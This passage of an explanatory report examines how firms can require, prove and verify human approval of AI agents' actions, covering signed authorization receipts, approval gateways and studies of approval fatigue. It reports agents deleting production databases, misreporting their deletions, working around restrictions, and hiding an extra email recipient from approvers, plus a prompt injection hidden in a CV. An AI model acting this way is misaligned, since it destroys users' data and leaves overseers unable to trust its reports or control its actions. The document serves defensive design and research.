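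A similar deletion hit DataTalks.Club, a site offering data courses. Its engineer, Alexey Grigorev, describes it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (published as alexeyondata). An agent ran a command in Terraform, a tool for creating and removing cloud infrastructure, and wiped the live course platform. Fortune (2026) traces this to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to distinguish what was real from what was safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from the cloud provider's support staff and, according to the full title of his account, now pays 10% more for the service.

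Grigorev wrote that he had relied too much on the agent by letting it make and execute the changes from start to finish. Requiring his approval first might have prevented the loss, but only if he had looked at what the command would destroy, because a request like "Clean up the duplicates?" would have been easy to approve.

Asking the agent to assess the damage is also unwise. After Replit's coding agent wiped a database in July 2025, the user told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the agent's account of the deletion because it was wrong.

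### Acting first in an emergency

Waiting for approval is sometimes more dangerous than acting without it. An emergency doctor may need the records of an unconscious patient assigned to someone else or to no one yet, when nobody is available to grant access. Many hospital systems let the doctor override the restriction through "break-glass" access, named after the glass over a fire alarm. US health privacy rules require a procedure for emergency access, and also require hospitals to identify each user and record activity in their systems.

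A well-designed override has stricter requirements than ordinary access. The doctor must sign in personally and give a reason, and the system alerts someone who must review the access afterward. IT departments use a similar arrangement for emergency administrator accounts, which they keep sealed until normal login fails. In both cases the organisation gives up the chance to refuse access beforehand, but it knows who used the access and why, and someone must review it.

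Review after the action can fail if people use the emergency override too often. Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg studied a hospital's access logs in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (2006). Staff used the override so often and so widely that it was hardly an exception, and the size of the log made it difficult to audit. A rising number of emergency overrides is therefore a reason to fix the ordinary permissions.

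Break-glass access also relies on deterrence. A doctor who looks up a neighbour's records out of curiosity can lose their job, but a later review gives an agent no comparable reason to hold back. Anthropic says most of the behaviours it disclosed in October were forms of "persistence", where Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. An agent that could declare its own emergencies would have an official way to work around restrictions.

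It seems safer to have a person declare the emergency, or a separate system detect it, and to give the agent only a few actions to use during it. For example, a firm might let an agent disconnect an infected laptop from the network at 3 a.m. and require the on-call engineer to review this within the hour, because waiting could let the attack spread and reconnecting a laptop is easy. The Philadelphia test and the mismatched credentials at PocketOS were not urgent in this way and could have waited until morning.

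### Ratification

A manager may review an action afterward and be happy with it. The law of agency, which deals with people who act on behalf of others, has an established rule for this case when the agent is human. A principal, the person or firm that someone acts for, can adopt an unauthorized act after the event. This is called ratification, and the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, covers it in sections 4.01 to 4.08.

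Suppose a clerk sells a manufacturer's spare printing press for $9,000 without authority to sell anything. If the manufacturer ratifies the sale, the sale has the same effect as if the clerk had been authorized from the start. The manufacturer can ratify by saying so, or by acting in a way that makes it reasonable to assume consent, such as keeping the money once it knows about the sale. Ratification is possible only if the clerk acted, or claimed to act, on the manufacturer's behalf.

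A firm isn't bound by its ratification if it didn't know the material facts and didn't realize it was missing them. If the clerk had secretly promised five years of free repairs, the firm might be able to get out of the deal. But a manager who ratifies a deal knowing they haven't read the terms takes the risk of what is in them.

Other limits protect people outside the firm. The firm can't ratify the sale after the buyer has withdrawn. If the press burns down before the firm ratifies, the firm can't then ratify the sale to make an unwilling buyer pay. Ratification also can't take away rights in the press that someone else acquired beforehand.

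In the invoice example, Adler's later note, "Approved, R.A.", might work as a ratification if Adler knew the amount, the account and the purpose of the payment. It would settle whether the firm accepts the payment. Recording it as a prior approval would still be wrong, because ratification means that the law treats an unauthorized act as if it had been authorized.

The analogy with AI agents is imperfect, mainly because an AI agent isn't a person. Under the Restatement's commentary, a computer program can't legally be a principal or an agent, and is instead an instrument of the people who use it. A firm that refuses to ratify a human clerk's contract may escape it, unless the firm had led the buyer to believe that the clerk had authority, and the buyer may have a claim against the clerk. If the firm used software instead, there is no clerk to pursue, and the firm may be responsible for what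 the software did whether or not anyone there ratifies it, so refusing to ratify could achieve very little.

Ratification also works much better for contracts than for other things agents do. A firm can adopt a purchase it would have made anyway. But Anthropic's approval would not have made the Philadelphia tip true, and PocketOS's approval of the deletion would not have restored its database.

### Can silence count as approval?

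Silence can sometimes count as ratification, because conduct can show consent. The buyer could reasonably take a manager's silence as acceptance if the manager received notice of all the terms of the clerk's sale, had a week to object, knew the buyer was relying on the deal, and banked the money.

A log entry that nobody objects to is usually much weaker evidence of approval. The manager may not have opened the log, or may have seen a line such as "payment completed" without the details needed to judge it. Nobody at Anthropic objected to the false tip for 72 days because the company didn't know about it, so the lack of objection wasn't evidence of approval.

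Silence means something only if the firm can show that a particular person was told about the action and its important details, had a duty to check it, had a real chance to object, and knew how others would interpret silence. Even then, it could count only as acceptance after the event.

Firms can avoid some confusion by recording exactly what happened in their logs. If Adler receives a list of payments on Monday and raises no objection by Wednesday, the entry should be "notice sent to R. Adler; no objection within 48 hours" rather than "approved by R. Adler", because Adler may never have made a decision.

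## How can anyone prove that a person approved an action beforehand?

An independent record that names Ruth Adler and the exact payment can show that an approval existed. The firm can show that the payment depended on that approval only if the payment system also checks the approval before moving the money.

In the email case, the record of Alvarez's approval came from an authorization server. Firms have used such servers for years. Agents make approval harder to prove because the need for it may become clear only partway through a task, and because the agent may write the text that the approver reads.

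### Clicks, grants and tokens

Agent software often asks for confirmation in its own window before a risky step. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* that these confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The software must tie each one to an authorization grant that a separate server issues, and the agent must not treat the click alone as enough.

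The six authors, who work at companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, wrote the document as a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). It describes an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), which is a model of the functions a firm needs, not a product. By September 2026, the IETF's WIMSE working group, which deals with the identity of software services, had adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft and replaced it with its own version. The July text explains how to use existing standards for agents and defines no new protocol. Its intended status is informational.

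The main one is OAuth 2.0, the standard behind screens that ask whether one app may read your calendar in another. With the invoice agent it would work roughly like this:

1. The agent sends Adler's browser to the authorization server.
2. Adler signs in there, preferably with a passkey (a login key kept on a device), and approves the access that the agent wants.
3. The server gives the agent a code. The agent proves its own identity and exchanges the code for an access token.
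4. The agent presents the token to the payment system, which decides whether to allow the request.

The token names both the agent and Adler. Adler never has to give the agent a password, and the payment log can show that the agent acted on Adler's behalf.

But an access token usually works for many transactions, so it is evidence of a permission and not of a decision about invoice 2291.

When an agent asks for something riskier, the authorization server can refuse or ask the user for further approval. Kasselman and colleagues suggest Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a protocol from the OpenID Foundation. The agent asks the server for approval, and the server contacts the user separately, such as through a notification in an authenticator app on their phone. The user answers the server directly, so the agent never handles the user's credentials.

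Transaction tokens protect a request after the payment system has accepted it. A large service may pass the request through many small programs. If it passes the access token along too, someone who finds that token in a log file could use it to make another payment or raise the amount. The service can instead exchange the access token for a short-lived transaction token that contains the amount and a unique transaction number, and that becomes invalid if anyone changes the amount. However, a server fills in those details, so the token doesn't show that a person saw them.

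The draft acknowledges that CIBA fits poorly when the need for approval arises in the middle of a task, because the client, here the agent, has to start the process. Suppose the agent has permission to pay the month's invoices and reaches one from a supplier with new bank details. The payment system may be the first to detect that a person should decide, but it can't start a CIBA request.

Lombardo's *Assembly Required* describes OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge, a follow-up draft meant to fill the gap. When an operation needs more authorization, the payment system would issue a signed challenge. The agent would pass the challenge to a client program, which would send it to the authorization server. The server would obtain the approval and issue a token for that one transaction. This seems better, because the system that holds the money would determine when approval is needed.

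### The European rule for online payments

European payment law dealt with a similar problem before AI agents existed. A bank customer who types in a one-time code shows that they are present, but a thief who intercepts the code could use it for a different payment.

The EU addresses this problem for remote payments with "dynamic linking", which Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389 requires. The payer must see the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both, so it stops working if either changes. The article also allows something close to a standing approval, in which one code covers a batch of payments and is specific to the total amount and the named payees.

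Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, use dynamic linking as their template for agents. The amount and payee describe a bank transfer fairly completely, but other actions have more arguments that determine what they do. An email has recipients, blind copies, text and attachments. A deletion command may name a single storage volume that holds both the live database and its backups, as happened at PocketOS. Somebody has to work out in advance which details matter, and the approval has to cover all of them.

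### A signed approval for a $2.4 million transfer

*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) extends the same idea to any action that software can describe precisely. It is an individual draft from one company, EMILIA Protocol, not a standard. One competing proposal, *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026), would pair a signed record of the exact request that a system authorized with a record of the request it then sent. Schrock's draft is worth following closely because it shows how much an approval must contain before a stranger can check it.

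In Schrock's example, an agent called agent-recon-7 proposes wire transfer 8841, for $2,400,000, at 17:21:04 on June 9, 2026. The company's policy requires two approvers for wires over $100,000.

The software first writes the proposal in a canonical form. This fixes the order and format of the fields, so that two programs describing the same transfer produce exactly the same text. It then computes a hash of that text:

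a = SHA-256(A)

where A is the canonical action and a is its fingerprint. If the account number is confidential, A can contain a hash of the number instead, as long as the payment system can compute the same hash.

Next, the software prepares a separate document for each approver to sign. One of the two is a controller whose identifier in the example is jchen-controller. Chen's document contains the following, among other things:

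| Field | In the example | Misuse it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Action hash | The fingerprint of the $2.4 million transfer | Using the approval for another transfer |
| Policy hash | Version 12 of the policy for wires over $100,000 | Judging the approval under different rules |
| Initiator | agent-recon-7 | Letting whoever proposed the transfer approve it |
| Audience | The company's payment system | Presenting the approval to some other system |
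| One-time number | A random value, different for each approver | Reusing an old signature |
| Attempt number | A random value, the same for both approvers | Combining signatures from two separate attempts |
| Expiry | 17:36:05, fifteen minutes after issue | Holding the approval back for later |

Chen's device should display the transfer from the same data that went into the hash, and not from a separate description. Chen then confirms with a fingerprint or PIN, and the device signs:

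c = SHA-256(C), s = Sign(k, c)

Here C is Chen's document, c is its hash, k is Chen's secret key and s is the signature. In the recommended version, k stays inside Chen's phone or security key, so the company running the approval service can send Chen requests but can't sign for Chen. Schrock also describes older systems in which the service holds the key and signs on the approver's behalf, and advises treating their receipts as the service's claim rather than the approver's signature. Approvers sign refusals too, so an agent's operator can't discard a refusal and claim that nobody answered.

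The second approver goes through the same steps with a separate document and one-time number. Both signatures are required to authorize the action. The two approvers must be different people, at least formally, and neither may be the initiator. This is the ordinary accounting practice of separating whoever requests a payment from whoever approves it.

The payment system should then check everything itself. It recomputes a and c, verifies both signatures, confirms that the approvers are the ones its own policy selects, and checks the time and the current version of the policy. The result is satisfied, refuse or indeterminate. It is indeterminate when the system can't reach something it needs, such as the current policy, and Schrock doesn't let that count as a pass.

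If the check succeeds, the payment system accepts the approval and marks it as used in a single indivisible step, so two copies of the request that arrive together can't both get through. In the example, Chen signs at 17:24:40 and the system records the approval as used at 17:25:02. The final receipt contains the action, the signatures, the record of use and a proof that the receipt is included in a log signed using public-key cryptography. An auditor with the right public keys can check the receipt years later without contacting the company that produced it.

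In this design, even a complete set of valid signatures is only evidence, and the authorization server still makes the decision. The server may examine the signatures and tie them to the grant it issues, which is how Schrock fits the proposal to the AIMS rule about on-screen confirmations.

### If the amount changes after signing

Suppose both approvers have signed, and the agent then asks the payment system to send $2,600,000. The system hashes the new proposal, gets a different value from the one Chen signed, and rejects the request.

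Someone who controlled the agent might try putting the new hash into Chen's document. That changes c, so Chen's signature no longer matches, and making a new one would require Chen's key. To send $2.6 million, they would have to ask both approvers to approve the new amount.

A transfer with a changed account number fails in the same way. The original transfer does too if the company replaces version 12 of its policy before the payment runs. A second request to send the original $2.4 million also fails, because the system has already marked the approval as used.

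None of this helps if the amount was wrong before Chen signed. If an attacker gets a false account number into the proposal before then, the cryptography will still prove that Chen approved the fraudulent transfer.

### What a valid receipt doesn't prove

Schrock acknowledges that a receipt shows only that a key registered to jchen-controller signed a particular action. Linking that key to a person named Jordan Chen depends on the company's directory of approvers. If the approval service controlled the directory, it could register its own key under Chen's name and wouldn't need to forge anything. The draft therefore requires the company itself to sign the directory, or a second party to vouch for each new entry.

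A receipt also doesn't prove that:

- Chen understood the transfer, or that the screen displayed it faithfully;
- the transfer was legal or safe;
- the money moved, since the record of use shows only that the system accepted the approval;
- Chen's key is still valid today;
- no other system accepted the same approval, unless the systems share a record of used approvals.

Two approvers can collude, and one person can hold two registered identities. Someone who steals a key can also sign something today and date it last month. To rule out such backdating, an auditor needs independent evidence of when the signature existed, such as an earlier copy of the log.

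There is little evidence of how well the design works in practice. Schrock reports computer-checked proofs that, within a simplified model, nobody can approve their own request or use an approval twice. Those proofs don't cover a hacked computer or a careless installation. The company's reference software still lacks three mechanisms that the draft requires, including the one that downgrades receipts when the approval service controls the directory. That mechanism is one of the more important protections, so a buyer should ask about it.

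### Making the action depend on the approval

A company can install all of this and still leave the payment system able to act without it. Schrock distinguishes three arrangements. In the strongest, which the example uses, the payment system itself checks the approval. In a weaker one, a program between the agent and the payment system checks it, and anyone who controls that program's code can bypass the check. In the weakest, the action runs with or without approval, and the receipts are only for auditors. Schrock says the most common overclaim in this field is confusing a proven protocol with an installation that can't be bypassed.

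*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) similarly states that "logs are not commit predicates", meaning that a log entry isn't a condition that software tests before it does something irreversible. The software may act without first reading an entry such as "Alice approved".

The main example is a coding agent that proposes a change to a company's software. A reviewer looks at the change and the test results and decides whether to merge it into the main code. Before agents, the person who approved a merge typically used their own login to carry it out, so the same person had to approve the change and make it. Now the agent may hold the login. The reviewer reads the change in one program, and the agent can merge it from another whether or not the reviewer has approved it.

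Bindschaedler and colleagues would take the login away from the agent and give it to an adapter, a separate program that performs only the irreversible step. The adapter acts if four conditions hold:

- The workflow actually passed through the approval step that the policy requires, and didn't reach the action by another branch.
- The decision used the same version of the policy, and the same state of the approval records, that the system fixed at the start.
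- The item about to go out is the one the reviewer approved. If the reviewer edited it, the record holds hashes of the original, the edit and the result, and only the result may go out.
- If the decision came from an earlier approval or an automatic rule, it passed the policy's tests for that and has a new record of its own.

The last condition matters because approvers get tired of answering the same question, and a firm might want to reuse Adler's decision when an identical request comes up. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated from public records of past human decisions that reuse would have avoided 0.9% of reviews of code changes, 16.8% of reviews of machine translations and 72% of decisions about writing suggestions.

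For writing suggestions, however, about 38% of the reused decisions differed from what the person actually decided the second time. The software counted two situations as identical if the preceding text, the prompt template and the policy version all matched, which evidently left out things that people cared about. People can also be inconsistent, so not every disagreement is an error. But an earlier approval is safe to reuse only if the comparison includes everything that mattered to the decision.

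The rest of the evidence shows little more than that the design is feasible. A checker gave the right answer on all 999 invented workflow plans, some with a missing or misplaced approval step. The system also reproduced the stored hash for all 252,386 items that had one. The researchers didn't compare the system with an approval system in real use, and their public data contained no proof of who the reviewers were.

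The approval check also depends on the agent not having another copy of the login. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that popular coding tools usually run commands with the user's own credentials within reach. Such an agent can bypass the adapter. The invoice agent could do the same if its payments went through a careful approval system but the online banking password was in a file it could read.

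### What the approver sees

A signature made on Adler's phone is hard to forge, but Adler can only judge what the phone displays. Even a notification from a trustworthy server could contain a description that the agent wrote.

According to Kodathala and colleagues, an approval protects nothing unless a compromised agent is unable to produce it and it covers exactly the action that then runs. A "reply yes to continue" prompt in the agent's chat fails the first condition. A phone notification showing the agent's own summary is better because the agent can't press the button, but the person is still approving a summary that may not match the action.

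The proposed alternative is a gateway, a program on a separate computer that every sensitive tool call must pass through. The gateway stores the call and builds an approval card directly from it, listing every recipient, account and file. The agent may add an explanation in a box marked as untrusted. The user's phone signs a hash of the stored call, and the gateway then runs that call. If the agent submits different arguments afterward, the gateway does not run them.

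In one test by Kodathala and colleagues, an agent that should email a report to the user's boss adds a hidden second recipient and leaves this out of its description. The researchers showed the request to 15 current AI models acting as automatic approvers. All 15 approved it when they saw the agent's description, and all 15 refused it when they saw the gateway's card.

Overall, the card raised the share of attacks that these models caught from 30% to 98%. It also led them to refuse 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test materials. In 27,108 scripted trials, the gateway stopped every attempt to swap the action after approval, use an approval twice or apply a limited approval to something it didn't cover. These attempts succeeded every time when approvals weren't tied to a specific action.

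The tests involved no human approvers, only AI models and simulated people. The figures therefore support the claim that the agent's description can hide what an approver needs to know, but they don't measure how often a busy finance manager would notice an extra recipient on an accurate card. The researchers designed both the attacks and the defence, but they reported where the defence failed. When the agent flooded a simulated person with requests, it still got an approval 45% to 60% of the time. Using the phone had no measurable benefit over an equally trustworthy card on the user's own computer, though this may not hold if an attacker controls the computer.

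Kodathala and colleagues also examined how approval works in ten existing agent frameworks, the toolkits that developers use to build agents. They could test eight approval mechanisms for whether the action that ran was the one the person had approved. Three passed, one passed in part, and four allowed another party or program to change the action after approval. From reading the software, the researchers concluded that no framework produced a signed record that an outsider could verify. Developers therefore can't assume that the standard approval pause ensures that only the approved action runs, or that it gives an auditor a record to check.

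Better designs exist outside the laboratory. Microsoft has published an approval design that hashes the whole action, and this design rejected changes made after approval. Google's payments protocol, which uses signed spending limits, rejected every attempt to alter what a signed authorization covered.

### Whether the answer controls the outcome

An approval system can also fail because of ordinary bugs. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* by giving agents the same task twice, with an approval the first time and a rejection the second. They then checked the business records instead of asking the agents what they had done.

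This tests two duties. The agent must not take the action after a "no", and it should take it after a "yes" as long as the action is still possible and the person's conditions still hold. The second duty gets less attention, but a lost approval can do harm if the action was to cancel a fraudulent payment or revoke a former employee's access.

Deng and colleagues ran their main experiments in a simulated online shop, where the agent cancels orders, exchanges items and changes addresses. They tested 100 paired cases with each of three models: GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. The agents completed 293 of the 300 approved actions, and none of the 300 rejected actions happened.

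They followed this with 3,300 new runs, 1,100 for each model, in which the person always approved. The runs tried five ways of presenting the approval, such as restating exactly what it covered or keeping a list of work still to do. The agents finished 3,232 and left 68 incomplete:

| Model | Approved runs | Left incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 1,100 | 44 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1,100 | 6 |
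| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1,100 | 18 |

The models mostly followed instructions. In the paired cases, some of the incomplete actions were real mistakes, such as carrying out one of two approved changes and then asking about the other again. At least one was arguably good behaviour, because the agent had found a price difference the customer didn't know about and asked for confirmation before going ahead. None of the 3,300 runs contained a rejection, so the evidence about refusals comes from the smaller experiments. For each model, zero failures in 100 is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 3.7%.

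The software around the models did worse. One framework paused for approval and recorded the "yes", but in 336 of 672 runs it lost track of the waiting step and failed to resume it. None of the 672 rejected actions ran. After the researchers repaired the code that tracks waiting steps, all 672 approved actions went through. In another framework, when a person approved two cancellations in one reply, only one took place.

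An agent could also act on an approval that no longer applied. In a simulated bank, a person approved a transfer on condition that a minimum balance remained in the account. Another payment then left too little money to make the transfer and keep that minimum. With each model, the agent made the transfer anyway in all four tests. In related tests, the person withdrew an approved transfer and asked for a different one, but the old transfer ran before the software processed the new message.

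These bank tests show a weakness that signatures alone would not remove. Only the balance had changed, so an approval tied only to the amount and the payee would still have matched. A firm that approves payments subject to a condition therefore needs the payment system to check that condition again just before it pays. A short expiry time also helps, but a balance can fall within fifteen minutes.

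Deng and colleagues also tested publicly shared workflows for n8n, a tool for connecting programs into automatic sequences. They selected 100 with an approval step and could make a fair comparison in 59. In four of these, the action went ahead after the person clicked "Reject". Three never checked which answer the person had given. The fourth followed its rejection route but wrote the status "Approved" at the end.

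Four out of 59 is about 7%, though the researchers chose workflows whose approval steps they could interpret, so this isn't an estimate for workflows in general. The shop cases were also deliberately difficult. The four workflows are troubling because each had a visible approval step and would have passed an inspection that only looked for one. They would also have seemed to work perfectly as long as people kept approving.

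A firm can check for this fault before it deploys an agent. It can submit the same test payment twice, approve one request and reject the other, and then look at the bank's record to see which payments went out.

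## Do people examine the actions they approve?

Even a signed record of Ruth Adler's approval can't show whether she compared the account number on the invoice with the one on file. To find out how often approvers examine what they approve, researchers have mixed ordinary requests with some that a careful person would refuse.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest such test. It used Claude Code, a coding agent that Anthropic sells, which can ask its user for permission before running a command. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the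 tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic also tested the same commands in auto mode, in which an AI classifier, rather than the user, checks each tool call. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed.

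| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The middle column of numbers gives little reason to hope that people will catch what software misses. Of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, the testers refused about 5%. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier stopped alone.

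The testers also did worse as they saw more prompts. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, which NIST calls consent fatigue. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to make the swap, so part of the drop may reflect differences between testers who reached 50 prompts and those who didn't. Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

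The comparison covers only dangerous commands. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so these figures alone don't show which reviewer a firm would prefer.

### What the testers had at stake

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own code, so a deleted database would not have harmed them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners about permission requests from coding agents, and 82.2% of the 107 who answered those questions said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. The 13.6% may therefore understate how careful the testers would be with their employer's live systems. But people who know that someone is evaluating them have a reason to be more careful than usual.

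Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since the same post announced that auto mode would become the default. An outside vendor recorded the clicks, which makes the result more credible, but Anthropic designed and published the comparison. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post named after Anthropic's, the developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour. He points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks hidden in what an agent reads.

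Commands are also unusually hard to judge from a prompt, much harder than a payment's amount and payee. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of file problems involving agents and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt hadn't made the command's effect clear (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains.

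So the experiment provides little evidence about how well prior approval works when a specialist who is responsible for the outcome gets a rare request with a clear explanation, which is when it ought to work best. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a business runs on.

### Prompts and plans

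In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show whether people examine the commands, because most of the commands are probably safe and a careful reviewer would approve them too.

Many users find ways to avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have at some point turned permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of 16 people who use agents, found that 13 chose "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. Only three said they read the prompts carefully. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that approving requests defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

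When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject 39% of the plans, compared with 3% of the permission prompts. People who click through commands are evidently still willing to reject a plan. A plan describes the work in terms the user cares about, and it arrives before the agent has started, when changing course is easy. A user who rejects one command in the middle of a task may not know what the agent will do instead.

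This suggests asking people fewer questions, and asking about the course of action instead of each technical step. But it doesn't show that people are good at spotting dangerous plans, because users could reject 39% of plans and still approve every harmful one. A user may reject a plan because they prefer another design or forgot to mention something, and Anthropic's figures don't separate those reasons from safety concerns. Nobody planted dangerous plans to test whether users would catch them.

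A plan also leaves details open. Adler might sensibly approve "pay this month's invoices from listed suppliers" and never see that one supplier's account number had changed. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes plan approval as a way to reduce interruptions, and notes that the most common prompts, which show a raw command on a single line, give the user the least information. If a firm replaces those prompts with plans, something else has to check the arguments that determine each action's effect when that action runs.

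### When people do refuse

People without a software background did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action, and they blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far.

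They took only 142 seconds on average to make all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. The session was short, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so nobody had time to get used to a long run of harmless requests.

Some of the approvals may have been reasonable. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Leaving out the airport call raises the share blocked to about 68%. The stakes were imaginary and the excesses mostly mild, so neither this result nor Anthropic's 13.6% measures how well a finance manager would perform.

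Approvers' decisions depend heavily on what they can see. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 960 requests, half of which broke an instruction from the user. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent asks to send a file built from the raw invoice rows. The file has an ordinary name, and the tool and recipient are both allowed, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know where the file came from.

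The volunteers approved 55% of the forbidden requests when they saw a short description of the action, 43.3% when the display added the exact arguments, and 32.5% when it also added the user's instruction and a log of the earlier steps. They approved 24.2% when the display stated the combined consequence, though that last improvement could be due to chance. Only 20 users saw each display.

The extra information in the log raised the median decision time from 16.3 seconds with the short description to 38.6 seconds, and lowered approvals of legitimate requests from 91.7% to 87.5%. People using the log had everything they needed on the screen but still approved almost a third of the requests they should have refused.

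An agent under an attacker's control is even harder to catch. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues gave 303 people ordinary tasks to do with agents that the researchers had compromised. One agent, for instance, ranked job candidates according to an instruction hidden in a CV. Among people who saw only a general warning at the start, 8.6% noticed anything unusual, compared with 25% of those who were interrupted by an alert at the suspicious output. The alerts helped most where checking was easy. They raised the share who noticed from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 7.9% to 15% in a travel-planning task.

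Participants with technical expertise did no better than the others. Participants reported afterward what they had noticed, but the study didn't measure whether they would have approved a harmful action, so it is only indirect evidence about approval. The paper also gives two different sets of group sizes, so the exact percentages may be unreliable.

### Confidence is a poor guide

Two studies suggest that having approvers confirm they have checked a request would do little to solve the problem.

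Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 programmers complete tasks with a coding agent. The researchers told participants that the automatic checks covered only basic functions, and in some tasks the agent's code contained a defect that passed those checks. The programmers found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

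Advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of the defects and beginners fixed 16.7%, though the groups had only seven and six people, respectively. Frequent use of agents made no measurable difference. A responsible specialist might therefore do considerably better than an average user, if their expertise is in the work itself.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the display to help people find an agent's errors. They ran three studies, each with 12 people, using an agent that browses the web. The final design showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster, but their overall accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the task reasonably.

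Both studies concern finished work, not permission to act, but they make it hard to trust approvers' accounts of their own care, including those in the survey by Salerno and colleagues. In that survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. However, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges. If that's true, people already divide their attention roughly as a firm would want, but the survey did not verify their answers.

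Evidence from real work is more mixed than the laboratory results. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that agents submitted to public software projects in 2025. Between the first and second halves of each person's record, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest tenth. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they had no direct measure of code quality and can't rule out that the agents improved.

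Even in the latest tenth of reviews, though, these reviewers approved only 42.4% of the time and otherwise commented or asked for changes. They were reviewing a whole piece of work that would become part of a project, which is more like judging a plan than approving a command. Their approval rate is perhaps the best sign that people reviewing agents need not end up approving without examining, even if their review tends to weaken.

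### Cigna's batch denials

People approved actions without examining them before AI agents existed. *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, March 2023) described a system called PXDX at Cigna, a large US health insurer. An algorithm flagged claims for tests and procedures that Cigna didn't consider acceptable for the diagnosis. Company doctors then signed off on the denials in batches. US insurance laws and regulations require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

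The investigation, by the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, drew on internal documents and interviews with former employees. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Rucker and colleagues also reported that a single doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month. "We literally click and submit," said a former Cigna doctor quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

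Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told ProPublica that it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. A former official who helped design the program said Cigna's lawyers had reviewed and approved the idea.

Patients filed a proposed class action that July. They argued that Cigna had wrongly handed the software its duty to evaluate claims, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023). Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case and disputed that PXDX was an "illegal scheme".

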